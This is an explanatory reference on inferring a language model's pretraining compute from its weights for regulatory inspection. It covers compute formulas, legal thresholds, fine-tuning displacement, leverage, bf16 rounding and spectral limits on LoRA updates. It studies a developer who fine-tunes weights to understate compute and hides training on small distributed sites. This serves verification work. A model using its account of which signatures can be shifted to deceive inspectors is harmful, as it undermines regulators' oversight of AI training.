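# Estimating Pretraining Compute from Model Weights after Light Fine-Tuning

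## What an inspector wants to learn from finished weights

A large language model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training the model on text. Estimating pretraining compute from the weights means using that file to estimate how much arithmetic the main training run used. This matters to regulators because several laws and one proposed treaty classify AI models by training compute, and regulators start from the developer's own figure. The estimate would be hard to make even from a model left unchanged after the main run. Almost every model an inspector examines has also gone through further, smaller rounds of training, which may obscure the evidence of the main run, accidentally or deliberately.

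### How the arithmetic adds up

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. During pretraining, the model processes a vast body of text and predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Fine-tuning uses much the same procedure on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, for example to make the model follow instructions or improve at mathematics. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, stress that the two stages use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the data and the effects. This similarity makes an inspector's job harder because the weights file doesn't record where one stage ended and the other began.

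For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter acts on every token, a short formula gives the compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight ought to change, costs about four operations more. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses this as the standard formula, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend it for large dense transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It leaves out the cost of comparing tokens with one another across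 a long context. That cost stays small while the context is well under twelve times the width of the model's layers. (The guidelines state this condition in terms of the parameter count, which looks like a slip; the 2020 scaling-law paper they cite uses the width.)

A dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has about 214 tokens per parameter, and the formula gives its training compute as 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector can count the parameters in the weight file, but the file doesn't record the number of training tokens, D, so the inspector only has to estimate D.

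A model's size alone is a poor guide to D. The European Commission's guidelines give worked examples of a 3.8-billion-parameter model that used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and a model with only 600 million parameters that used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. D also counts repeated tokens. In another example from the guidelines, a model went over 61 billion distinct tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

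For a mixture-of-experts model, the N in the formula has to be the active parameters, meaning those used for any one token. A small routing network in such a model sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, and the token skips the rest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active, and its developer reports 14.8 trillion training tokens. The active count gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure that Rahman lists. The full count would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold. An inspector can normally work out the active count from the architecture, so D remains the unknown here too.

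The formula also assumes that N stayed the same throughout training. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss model expansion, in which a developer trains a small network, enlarges it and continues training, and they estimate that this reduces compute by 20 to 76 percent. For a model trained this way, using the parameter count in the file overstates the compute used on the early tokens.

### Which rules depend on the number

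| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | Training tokens at which a dense 70-billion-parameter model reaches it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty, fine-tuning | 10^23 | 238 billion | Proposal only |
| Proposed treaty, pretraining | 10^24 | 2.4 trillion | Proposal only |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | 24 trillion | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 238 trillion | Enacted September 2025 |

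The European rule has the strongest enforcement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models in capability. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and then assess and mitigate systemic risks. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April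 that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models expected to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to one.

California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its legal status is less settled because federal officials have opposed state AI rules. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) covers a presidential order against such laws, and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal to bar states from writing or enforcing laws on model development for three years. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) still listed California, New York and Illinois among the states with frontier-AI legislation.

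The treaty limits come from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues. As Rahman summarises it, the agreement would ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23, and would allow but monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. No state has adopted it. It is useful here mainly because its limits are the strictest proposed, and lower limits mean more models whose history someone might want to check.

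Both enacted laws add fine-tuning to the total. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European count is also cumulative, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the start of the large pretraining run as work on the same model. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a fixed value, which Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives as a third of 10^25 if the original was a high-impact model and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The earlier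 US reporting rule, Executive Order 14110, was in force until January 2025 and left unclear how to treat fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning under that rule once it passed 15 percent of the original compute, roughly the level at which they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 percent.

Light fine-tuning, which here means further training that uses at most about one percent of the pretraining compute, is far below all of these thresholds. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, one percent is 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 150 billion tokens. That hardly changes the total, and even the treaty's separate limit would allow it. It matters to an inspector because it might alter the evidence about the pretraining compute.

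### The case to be tested

Suppose a developer pretrains a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens. That takes 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold. The developer declares only 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would require no notification. Before handing over the weights, it lightly fine-tunes the model so that an inspector's measurements will match the declared figure. The inspector wants to know whether the weights can still reveal that the declaration is false.

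Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives the standard description of the two parties. A Verifier wants to know whether a developer, the Prover, has kept to the rules. The Prover may gain from breaking them but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A fair chance of detection might therefore be enough to deter a company facing a fine of 3 percent of its turnover, even if disguise remains possible. A government with more at stake may well accept a higher risk of being caught.

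The precision an inspector needs depends on how much the developer has understated its compute. The European Commission asks providers to report compute to within 30 percent, but providers have training logs and hardware records. Weights alone are unlikely to allow that accuracy. The developer in the example has understated D by a factor of two. For a model of this size with a declared total of 6.3 × 10^24, any true total above the threshold implies an understatement by a factor of at least 1.6. Detecting gaps of that size is a more realistic goal.

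Most frontier models are fine-tuned for reasons unrelated to inspection, but this may still shift an inspector's measurements. The inspector can correct for an accidental shift by measuring models with known histories before and after typical fine-tuning and adjusting for the average difference. This correction doesn't work against a developer who chooses the fine-tuning data and method to make a model look less trained than it is while keeping the abilities gained from the extra training. Evidence about accidental shifts is therefore only weak evidence about deliberate ones. If instruction tuning barely moves a statistic, this shows that honest developers rarely disturb it, but not how far a developer could move it on purpose.

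### What there is to measure

Here, a *signature* is any measurable property of finished weights that varies with the amount of pretraining. The candidate signatures are based on a few ideas from linear algebra and machine learning.

Most of a model's weights are in large rectangular tables of numbers called matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another, stretching some directions of the input more than others. The stretching factors are its singular values, and the list of them from largest to smallest is its singular spectrum. Training starts from matrices of random numbers, whose spectra have a smooth, predictable shape. Training changes that shape, so the size of the change may give some information about how long training lasted.

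Fine-tuning adds an update matrix, ΔW, to each weight matrix W. In full fine-tuning, each entry of ΔW can take any value. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of trainable values by building ΔW as the product of two thin matrices and training only those. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a rank-16 LoRA update has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4 percent as many. However, a rank-16 update can change what the matrix does along at most 16 independent input directions.

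Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and ln 8, or about 2.08, if it was 1/8. Pretraining lowers the average loss over a long text. If N is known, a lower average loss suggests a larger D, although better data also lowers the loss.

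Developers usually store weights at 16 bits each. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, often 4, which leaves only 16 possible levels for each weight, so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. The rounding makes the model somewhat worse, as measured by the rise in its cross-entropy loss. This rise tends to be larger in models trained on many tokens for their size. The pattern is regular enough that researchers have fitted a scaling law to it, which an inspector could try to use to estimate the number of training tokens from the rise in loss.

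### A common yardstick

These measurements come in different units, and a change of 0.02 in loss cannot be set beside a change of 5 percent in a singular value. The *inferred-token shift* puts them on one scale. Take a signature and the curve that links it to the number of training tokens for a model of known size. Read off the number of tokens the signature implies before fine-tuning, then the number it implies afterwards, and divide:

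inferred-token shift = tokens inferred after fine-tuning ÷ tokens inferred before

A shift of 1 means fine-tuning did not change the estimate. The developer in the example needs a shift of 0.5 to make 30 trillion tokens look like 15 trillion. Because N stays fixed, the inferred compute changes by the same factor.

The shift depends as much on how steeply the signature grows with D as on what fine-tuning does to the weights. If a signature grows as the square root of D and fine-tuning lowers it by 10 percent, the estimate of D shifts by a factor of 0.9 squared, or 0.81, and the 30-trillion-token model looks like one trained on about 24 trillion. If the signature grows only as the tenth root of D, the same reduction shifts the estimate by a factor of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, and the model looks like one trained on 10.5 trillion. Fine-tuning can therefore easily spoil an estimate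 based on a signature that responds only weakly to training, even if the signature is measured precisely.

The inferred-token shift deliberately excludes any error the estimate already had before anybody tampered with the model. If the inspector's curve gives an estimate of 45 trillion tokens for the 30-trillion-token model, a shift of 0.5 lowers that estimate to 22.5 trillion, still well above the declared 15 trillion. The two errors multiply, and it helps to track them separately. The shift is this reference's own measure. Researchers report losses, norms and spectra, and any shift given in later sections is converted from their figures.

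### How much anyone knows, and why weights are worth the trouble

Very little research directly addresses the inspector's question. In *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, a university lecture from April 2026, Finlayson (2026) lists whether one can infer from an open-weight model how it was trained as "an open question". He gives the example of Muon, a recent optimizer that evens out the singular values of each update. Models trained with it might have weight matrices whose singular values vary unusually little, but he notes that this has not yet been researched. The lecture also covers marks that identify a particular model. The directions of a model's weights change little over further training, which makes them usable as a fingerprint, but fine-tuning can erase other identifying marks while leaving capability intact. Signatures of pretraining compute might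 persist like the weight directions or be erased like the other marks.

The more obvious way to police training compute is to monitor the chips. Under Shavit's proposal, chips would save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep a transcript of each training run, which an inspector could check by rerunning parts of it. Such records would be far stronger evidence than anything in the finished weights, but they mostly do not exist yet. Shavit notes that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, from features built into chips to whistleblower programmes. They conclude that the layers relying on chips and attached devices will probably remain open to circumvention until substantial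 further research is done. Weight inspection could help with one of the tasks they describe, checking that a declared model has the history its developer claims. It cannot help with another, finding undeclared models, because a developer who hides the chips and never releases the model leaves no weights to examine.

Rahman argues that a developer could realistically train a model on hidden chips and then release it. His simulations spread a training run over many small sites joined by ordinary internet connections, each no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and so below any proposed registration requirement. He estimates that such a run could pass 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million of hardware, and that $1.6 million would be enough for 10^24. Small sites have little memory, which limits the size of the model, so the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient.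 In the simulated run at 10^25 FLOP, the model is overtrained sevenfold. If the simulations are right, the runs most able to escape a data-centre monitor would produce models trained on unusually many tokens per parameter, and signatures of heavy training should be easiest to find in such models.

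## Measuring how far fine-tuning moved the weights

The developer in the example needs its fine-tune to halve the number of training tokens that an inspector infers. Whether a light fine-tune can do that depends partly on how much it changes the weights. An inspector who has both the finished model and the checkpoint it started from (a saved copy of the weights) can calculate the change directly. The inspector first confirms that the checkpoint is the model's parent, then compares the two copies matrix by matrix, and finally checks whether rounding has hidden or destroyed part of the change. An inspector with only the finished model has to estimate the change from what is typical of models whose developers have published both versions.

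### Two measures of change

Let W be a matrix in the base model and W′ the same matrix after fine-tuning, so that the update is ΔW = W′ − W. The size of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compares base and fine-tuned matrices with two measures:

relative displacement = ‖ΔW‖ ÷ ‖W‖

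cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries of W and W′) ÷ (‖W‖ × ‖W′‖)

A relative displacement of 0.01 means the update is 1 percent as large as the matrix it changes. The cosine is 1 when the two matrices point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Doubling every weight would leave the cosine at 1 but give a displacement of 1, so neither measure is enough alone. The cosine also barely changes when updates are small. If an update is perpendicular to the base matrix, the cosine is 1 ÷ √(1 + d²), where d is the displacement, so a displacement of 0.15 gives a cosine of 0.989 and one of 0.001 gives 0.9999995. The cosine is therefore a good test of ancestry but a poor measure of how much fine-tuning a model has had.

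Published displacements are not always comparable. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports a displacement of 0.085 percent for one training stage of a small model, OLMo 2 1B, while *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports 0.4 percent for the same stage. Shiromani counts every parameter in the model, whereas Altaf counts only the attention and feed-forward matrices and leaves out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. That difference probably explains most of the gap. An inspector needs to settle on which parameters to count before comparing a model with published figures.

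### Finding the right base

The main base release may not be the checkpoint that was fine-tuned. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models, including OLMo 2 1B, with many intermediate checkpoints. When Altaf compared the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B with the main base release, the cosine between their weights was 0.00 across all 112 matrices, so the two models do not share a random starting point. The fine-tuned model came from the last checkpoint of a separate mid-training run (a shorter phase on selected data after the main run), which the institute had published only as a side branch. The cosine between that checkpoint and the fine-tuned model was 0.995.

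Using the wrong base model would have greatly inflated the measured displacement. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm have a relative displacement of √2, or about 1.41, while the true figure here was 0.098. The update computed from the wrong base had normal-looking rank statistics, so the mistake was detectable only from the cosine.

Labels are little help in identifying a fine-tuned model's base. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that the base-model field on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, is optional and unverified, and that over 60 percent of models there document no parentage. Their method instead compares small samples of weights taken at fixed positions. It also works on merged models, which have several parents, and in one test it recovered the mixing proportions to within 0.011 of the published values.

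However, a low cosine does not prove that two models are unrelated. The neurons in a feed-forward layer have no natural order, and anyone can shuffle them without changing what the layer computes. Wang did this to one block of a Qwen model, and the feed-forward cosine with the model's fine-tuned version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002, while the block's outputs stayed the same up to rounding error. Thakur and Khoury designed a test of ancestry for such cases in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026). In their experiments on GPT-2 and smaller networks, the test perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from independent models, and its score did not change when they rearranged the weights in ways that preserved the model's function. Shuffling rows or columns also leaves a matrix's singular values unchanged, so it could mislead an inspector about ancestry without affecting an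 estimate based on the singular spectrum.

None of these tests can show that a base checkpoint is unaltered. A developer could supply a checkpoint it had already altered, and that checkpoint's cosine similarity with the finished model would still be high.

### How far each stage goes

Early evidence that fine-tuned models stay close to their base comes from BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned BERT on eight language tasks and measured the angle between its attention matrices before and after. The angles ranged from about 0.2 to 5 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for unrelated matrices. The largest angle corresponds to a relative displacement of roughly 0.085. The distance grew with the number of fine-tuning steps.

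Current models go through several kinds of fine-tuning, and some move the weights hundreds of times further than others, so how close a model stays to its base depends heavily on which kinds it went through. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training program rewards the good ones. Shiromani measured all of these in Olmo 3 7B, a newer model from the same institute. The SFT stages had displacements of 0.15 to 0.16, while the DPO and reinforcement-learning stages of Olmo 3 and two other models of similar size, Tülu 3 and Zephyr, all had displacements between 0.0004 and 0.0015.

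The Olmo 3 figure for SFT is near the top of the usual range. Shiromani measured displacements as low as about 0.01 in other SFT releases and in instruct models, which developers have trained to follow instructions. Wang compared eight base models with their instruct versions and found average displacements from 0.006 for Mistral 7B v0.3 to 0.156 for Llama 3.2 1B. The instruct version of Google's first Gemma 2B was above even this range, with a displacement of 0.61, twelve times that of its successor.

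Compute does not explain these differences. In Shiromani's own experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B, SFT always used 600 batches of eight examples, which is negligible next to the model's pretraining. The final displacement was 0.0013, 0.006 or 0.037, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps. DPO with the highest learning rate reached 0.030, more than 20 times the displacement in any of the three larger models' DPO stages. Released DPO stages move the weights little at least partly because developers use gentle settings. A developer who uses no more than one percent of the pretraining compute for fine-tuning can still move the weights a long way.

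Pretraining moves the weights further than fine-tuning does, but the distance is a poor guide to how much pretraining took place. The last 814 steps of Olmo 3's main run gave a displacement of 0.027, and the last 10,814 steps, 13 times as many, gave only 0.073. The last 100,814 steps, about 7 percent of the main run, gave 0.156, which is as far as the SFT stages moved the weights. The training between the end of the main run and the released base model gave 0.37. Including the last 142,000 steps of the main run raised this only to 0.38, because movements in unrelated directions do not simply add up.

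A cosine check separates ordinary instruct models from specialists fairly well. Altaf found a cosine of at least 0.99 for all seven general instruct models tested, and between 0.20 and 0.60 for three maths and code models in the Qwen2.5 family. The specialists' updates were 89 to 156 percent as large as the base weights. Wang found the same split, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.75 for the specialists, probably higher because Wang's averages count small normalisation vectors as much as large matrices. The specialists went through continual pretraining on large maths or code corpora, which is far more training than a light fine-tune.

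Wang also mixed the weights of base and fine-tuned models in varying proportions. For four general instruct models, no mixture had a higher loss than the instruct model. For two specialist models, mixing raised the loss by more than 6.7, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 800. If a developer declares only a light fine-tune but the cosine is well below 0.9, the inspector may be comparing against the wrong base model, or the neurons may have been shuffled. If neither is the case, the declaration is doubtful.

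Displacement also limits how far some signatures can move. An update with displacement d changes the norm of a matrix by at most a fraction d. Suppose, for illustration, that a signature equals this norm and grows as the tenth root of the number of training tokens, the sensitive case in the previous section. A DPO stage with a displacement of 0.001 could then change the inferred number of tokens by at most about 1 percent. An SFT stage with a displacement of 0.15 could in principle multiply the inferred number by as little as 0.2, but only if the update pointed straight back towards zero. A perpendicular update of the same size would multiply it by 1.12.

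### Why a small update can change behaviour sharply

Signatures based on a model's predictions have no such simple limit, because the effect of an update depends on its direction as well as its size. Shiromani's measure of this is *leverage*, which takes four steps to calculate:

1. Take the checkpoint from just before the training stage and record its probabilities for the next token throughout a fixed text. Shiromani's main text has about 51,000 tokens from web pages, chats, maths and code.
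2. Move the weights a tiny distance along the update and measure how much the probabilities change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. (Shiromani calculates it from derivatives instead of actually moving the weights, which avoids rounding errors.)
3. For small movements, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. Dividing it by the squared relative displacement therefore gives a constant, c, for that direction.
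4. Calculate the same constant for several random directions from the same checkpoint, and average them.

leverage = c for the update ÷ average c for random directions

A leverage of 1 means that the update changes the outputs no more than a random change of the same size would. The effect grows with the square of the change's size, so a random change would have to be √leverage times as large as the update to have the same effect. The last column of the table shows each of Shiromani's measurements after this conversion.

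| Stage (7–8 billion parameters) | Relative displacement | Leverage | Random displacement with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0004–0.0014 | 378–22,570 | 0.02–0.13 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 | 0.02–0.03 |
| SFT | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Pretraining, windows ending at the base | 0.37–0.38 | 0.78–0.95 | 0.33–0.37 |

The displacements differ by a factor of about 1,000, but the equivalent random displacements differ by a factor of only about 20. The conversion is rough for SFT and pretraining because it assumes small movements, and each stage starts from a different checkpoint. Still, the conversion shows that an update of less than a thousandth of the weights' norm can matter. Tülu 3's DPO stage had a displacement of only 0.00084, but it changed the outputs about as much as a random displacement of 0.13 would have.

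Random changes of that size are very damaging. Altaf added a random change to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B that was as large as the model's real post-training update, about 13 percent of the size of the weights. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 59.5 percent to about 5 percent, whereas the real update produced an instruct model that scored 64.5 percent. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the displacement or the amount of change in the outputs whether an update helped or harmed the model.

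Leverage can be so high because most directions in a space of billions of weights hardly affect the outputs. Training follows the gradient, which favours directions that affect them more, and it changes many weights in a coordinated way. Shiromani tested how much this coordination matters by randomising the sign of each weight's change while keeping its size. For OLMo 2 1B's DPO update, this reduced the effect on outputs about 1,000-fold.

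Over pretraining windows of 30,000 steps or more, by contrast, the net movement affected prediction loss on ordinary prose about as much as a random change of the same size, although the effect on maths and code was sometimes greater. Shiromani's explanation is that each step depends on a small sample of the data, and late in training the resulting noise builds up about equally in all directions, so the weights keep drifting when there is little left to learn. The same stretch of training could therefore affect weight statistics and prediction loss quite differently, which is one reason for an inspector to measure both.

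Leverage depends on more than the training stage. In Shiromani's controlled runs with standard settings, both SFT and DPO lost leverage as the weights moved further from their starting point. At an equal displacement of 0.001, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from how far each stage had already moved the weights, and the loss function and batch size also matter.

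### Updates that rounding hides or destroys

The usual 16-bit format for released weights, bf16, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so neighboring values near a weight w are between w/256 and w/128 apart. Singh (2026) explains in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* that rounding therefore removes any change smaller than 1/512 of the weight. A single step of 0.00001, a common size in fine-tuning, cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004.

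Training programs can avoid the problem by keeping a second copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format, and rounding only the copy they use for calculation. Small changes then accumulate in the fp32 copy until they are large enough to appear in the rounded one. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) point out in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that these changes are permanently lost when training uses bf16 alone. Even with an fp32 copy, changes reach the rounded weights late, and *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) attributes slower reinforcement learning in bf16 to this "weight sticking".

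Training without the precise copy is common in at least robot control. Singh examined twelve open code repositories for fine-tuning robot-control models, and nine had a default or documented recipe that did this. In Singh's own runs without the copy, rounding erased at least 79 percent of the updates at every check, yet the training loss kept falling. Altaf made the same mistake in a first round of experiments and had to repeat them because 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. Shiromani found that, at the two lower learning rates tested, the same recipe moved the model 1.5 to 14 times further with a precise copy than without one, and bf16 training also reduced leverage by up to a factor of seven.

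Rounding does much less harm when it happens only as the model is saved. In the released DPO version of OLMo 2 1B, 48 percent of the weights are identical to those of its parent. But when Shiromani re-ran the recipe in fp32 and rounded the result, the leverage changed by only 3 percent. Rounding removes the smallest changes, which contribute little to the total.

The share of unchanged weights is an unreliable measure of how much fine-tuning took place. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6 and 18.8 percent of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent. Many of these "unchanged" weights had been receiving updates too small for bf16 to record, since most of the apparent gaps disappeared when they raised the learning rate. An inspector can also look at which weights stayed the same. If every weight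 above a certain size is identical to its value in the parent model, bf16-only training is a likely cause. Rounding to bf16 only at the end of training should produce a more gradual pattern, since the accumulated changes differ in size.

Unchanged weights can also help identify the parent model. Singh checked 40 public fine-tunes of one robot-control model and found that 22 percent of the weights sampled from a typical fine-tune were still exactly equal to the base model's. In a model trained from scratch, only 0.1 percent matched.

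## What low-rank and sparse updates can change in a weight matrix

Relative displacement measures the size of an update, but an inspector also needs to know how much an update of that size can change a matrix's statistics. Many of these statistics depend only on the matrix's singular values, and linear algebra limits how far an update can move them, based on its size and rank (the number of independent directions in it). Unlike averages over honest models, these limits apply to every possible update, including one a developer designed to mislead. However, a few commonly used statistics can still change substantially within these limits.

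### Three limits on the spectrum

Take an n by n matrix W with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ, and write σₖ′ for the singular values of W′ = W + ΔW. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value moves by more than the largest singular value of the update:

|σₖ′ − σₖ| ≤ σ₁(ΔW)

Adding ΔW to W changes each singular value σₖ by at most σ₁(ΔW), the largest singular value of ΔW. Every k-dimensional subspace of inputs has a minimum factor by which W stretches the vectors in it, and σₖ is the largest of these minimums. For an input of length 1, adding ΔW changes the length of the output by at most σ₁(ΔW), so each minimum, and therefore σₖ, changes by at most that much.

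Mirsky's inequality limits the movement of the whole spectrum by the Frobenius norm of the update:

√(sum of (σₖ′ − σₖ)²) ≤ ‖ΔW‖

To derive the inequality, we expand ‖W′ − W‖² into ‖W′‖² + ‖W‖² minus twice the sum of the products of matching entries. The two squared norms are the sums of the squared singular values. The sum of products is at most σ₁σ₁′ + σ₂σ₂′ + …, with equality when both matrices have the same left and right singular vectors in the same order. Substituting this maximum gives the result.

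Dividing both sides by ‖W‖ turns the right-hand side into the relative displacement. The DPO and reinforcement-learning stages in the previous section had displacements of at most 0.0015, so across the whole model they moved the singular values by at most 0.15 percent of the weights' norm. The smallest singular values could still have changed a lot relative to their own size.

The third limit, interlacing, depends on the update's rank, not its size. An update of rank r sends an (n − r)-dimensional subspace of inputs to zero, so W and W′ give the same output for those inputs. If W has k singular values of at least s, it stretches every input in some k-dimensional subspace by a factor of at least s. The two subspaces share at least k − r dimensions, so W′ has at least k − r singular values of at least s. The same argument works with W and W′ exchanged, so the number of singular values above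 any chosen level changes by at most r, and their cumulative distribution shifts by at most r/n.

A rank-16 LoRA update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can change the fraction of singular values above any threshold by at most 16/4,096, or 0.4 percentage points. However large the update is, the new matrix's 2,048th singular value must lie between the 2,032nd and the 2,064th of the original. A signature based on the median or the general shape of the spectrum is therefore very hard to change with an ordinary LoRA fine-tune.

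If the update is orthogonal to W, meaning that the products of their matching entries sum to zero, a displacement of d multiplies the Frobenius norm by √(1 + d²). A displacement of 0.15 raises the norm by 1.1 percent, and one of 0.001 raises it by 0.00005 percent.

### Statistics the limits barely protect

Interlacing places no upper limit on the r largest singular values after a rank-r update. A rank-16 update can raise the top 16 as far as its norm allows, which particularly affects the spectral norm (the largest singular value), the stable rank, and power-law fits to the top of the spectrum.

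Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value. In the square attention matrices of two small pretrained models, Altaf measured average stable ranks of 6 to 9 percent of the maximum. Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a stable rank of 256, or 6 percent of the maximum, so that its largest singular value is one sixteenth of its Frobenius norm. A rank-1 update with a displacement of 0.0625, well within the usual range for supervised fine-tuning, could double that singular value. The stable rank would fall from 256 to 65, while the Frobenius norm would rise by only 0.6 percent and the other 4,095 singular values would stay the same.

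Power-law fits describe how quickly large values become rare. A common estimator of the exponent uses the k largest eigenvalues, here the squared singular values λ₁ to λₖ:

exponent = 1 + k ÷ (sum of ln(λᵢ/λₖ))

Raising the 16 largest singular values by 50% would lower a fitted power-law exponent of 3 to about 2.6 if the fit uses the top 100 values, but only to 2.97 if it uses the top 2,048. In the example matrix, this increase would take a displacement of at most 0.125. An inspector who relies on power-law fits should therefore check how many values each fit uses.

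If the inspector knows the stable ranks of both W and ΔW, Weyl's inequality still limits how much the spectral norm can change. The largest relative change is the displacement multiplied by √(stable rank of W ÷ stable rank of ΔW). Altaf's averages for supervised fine-tuning of those square matrices give multipliers of roughly 1.2 to 2.9, so a displacement of 0.15 could change the spectral norm by at most 18 to 44 percent. The change would reach that limit only if the update's strongest direction lined up exactly with that of W.

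### LoRA adds new dominant directions

In practice, LoRA often changes the top of the spectrum. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared matrices' singular vectors, the directions that belong to their singular values, before and after fine-tuning. The paper calls one of the ten strongest directions in a fine-tuned matrix an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity to every direction in the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

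LoRA models had many intruders, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. This held for RoBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and for Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on maths or code. In Llama 2, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 maths model had none. Four LoRA variants also produced intruders.

Intruders can arise when an update adds a random direction to a weight matrix. In thousands of dimensions, such a direction is nearly perpendicular to each of the matrix's singular vectors. If its strength is greater than σ₁, it becomes the top singular direction and moves all the others down one place. In actual training, intruders develop gradually as their singular values grow, and higher learning rates produce more of them. Shuttleworth and colleagues also attribute them partly to the way LoRA multiplies two matrices, which exaggerates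 differences in strength between directions. When they fixed one of the two matrices and trained only the other, the number of intruders fell sharply.

Intruders also affect the model's loss on ordinary text. Across the RoBERTa runs, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on text like the pretraining data. In Llama 2, its rank correlation with a benchmark measure of forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix of a rank-256 Llama 2 maths model to 30 percent of its strength. This removed a third of the rise in pretraining loss from fine-tuning, while accuracy on maths problems fell by only 0.1 percent. The same few directions in a LoRA fine-tune can therefore change both a spectral signature and a loss signature.

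If an inspector has the base checkpoint, intruder dimensions are good evidence of a low-rank update. Their absence is weaker evidence that there was no such update, because a model can learn its new task with few of them.

### Full fine-tuning is not low-rank, but it is concentrated

Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of the update, so interlacing helps only if real updates are low-rank. Whether they are depends on how rank is measured. Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples, then applied five measures of rank to the update and to pure noise, taken as the difference between two random initialisations of the model. In this table, each result is a percentage of the maximum possible rank, and the energy of a direction is its squared singular value.

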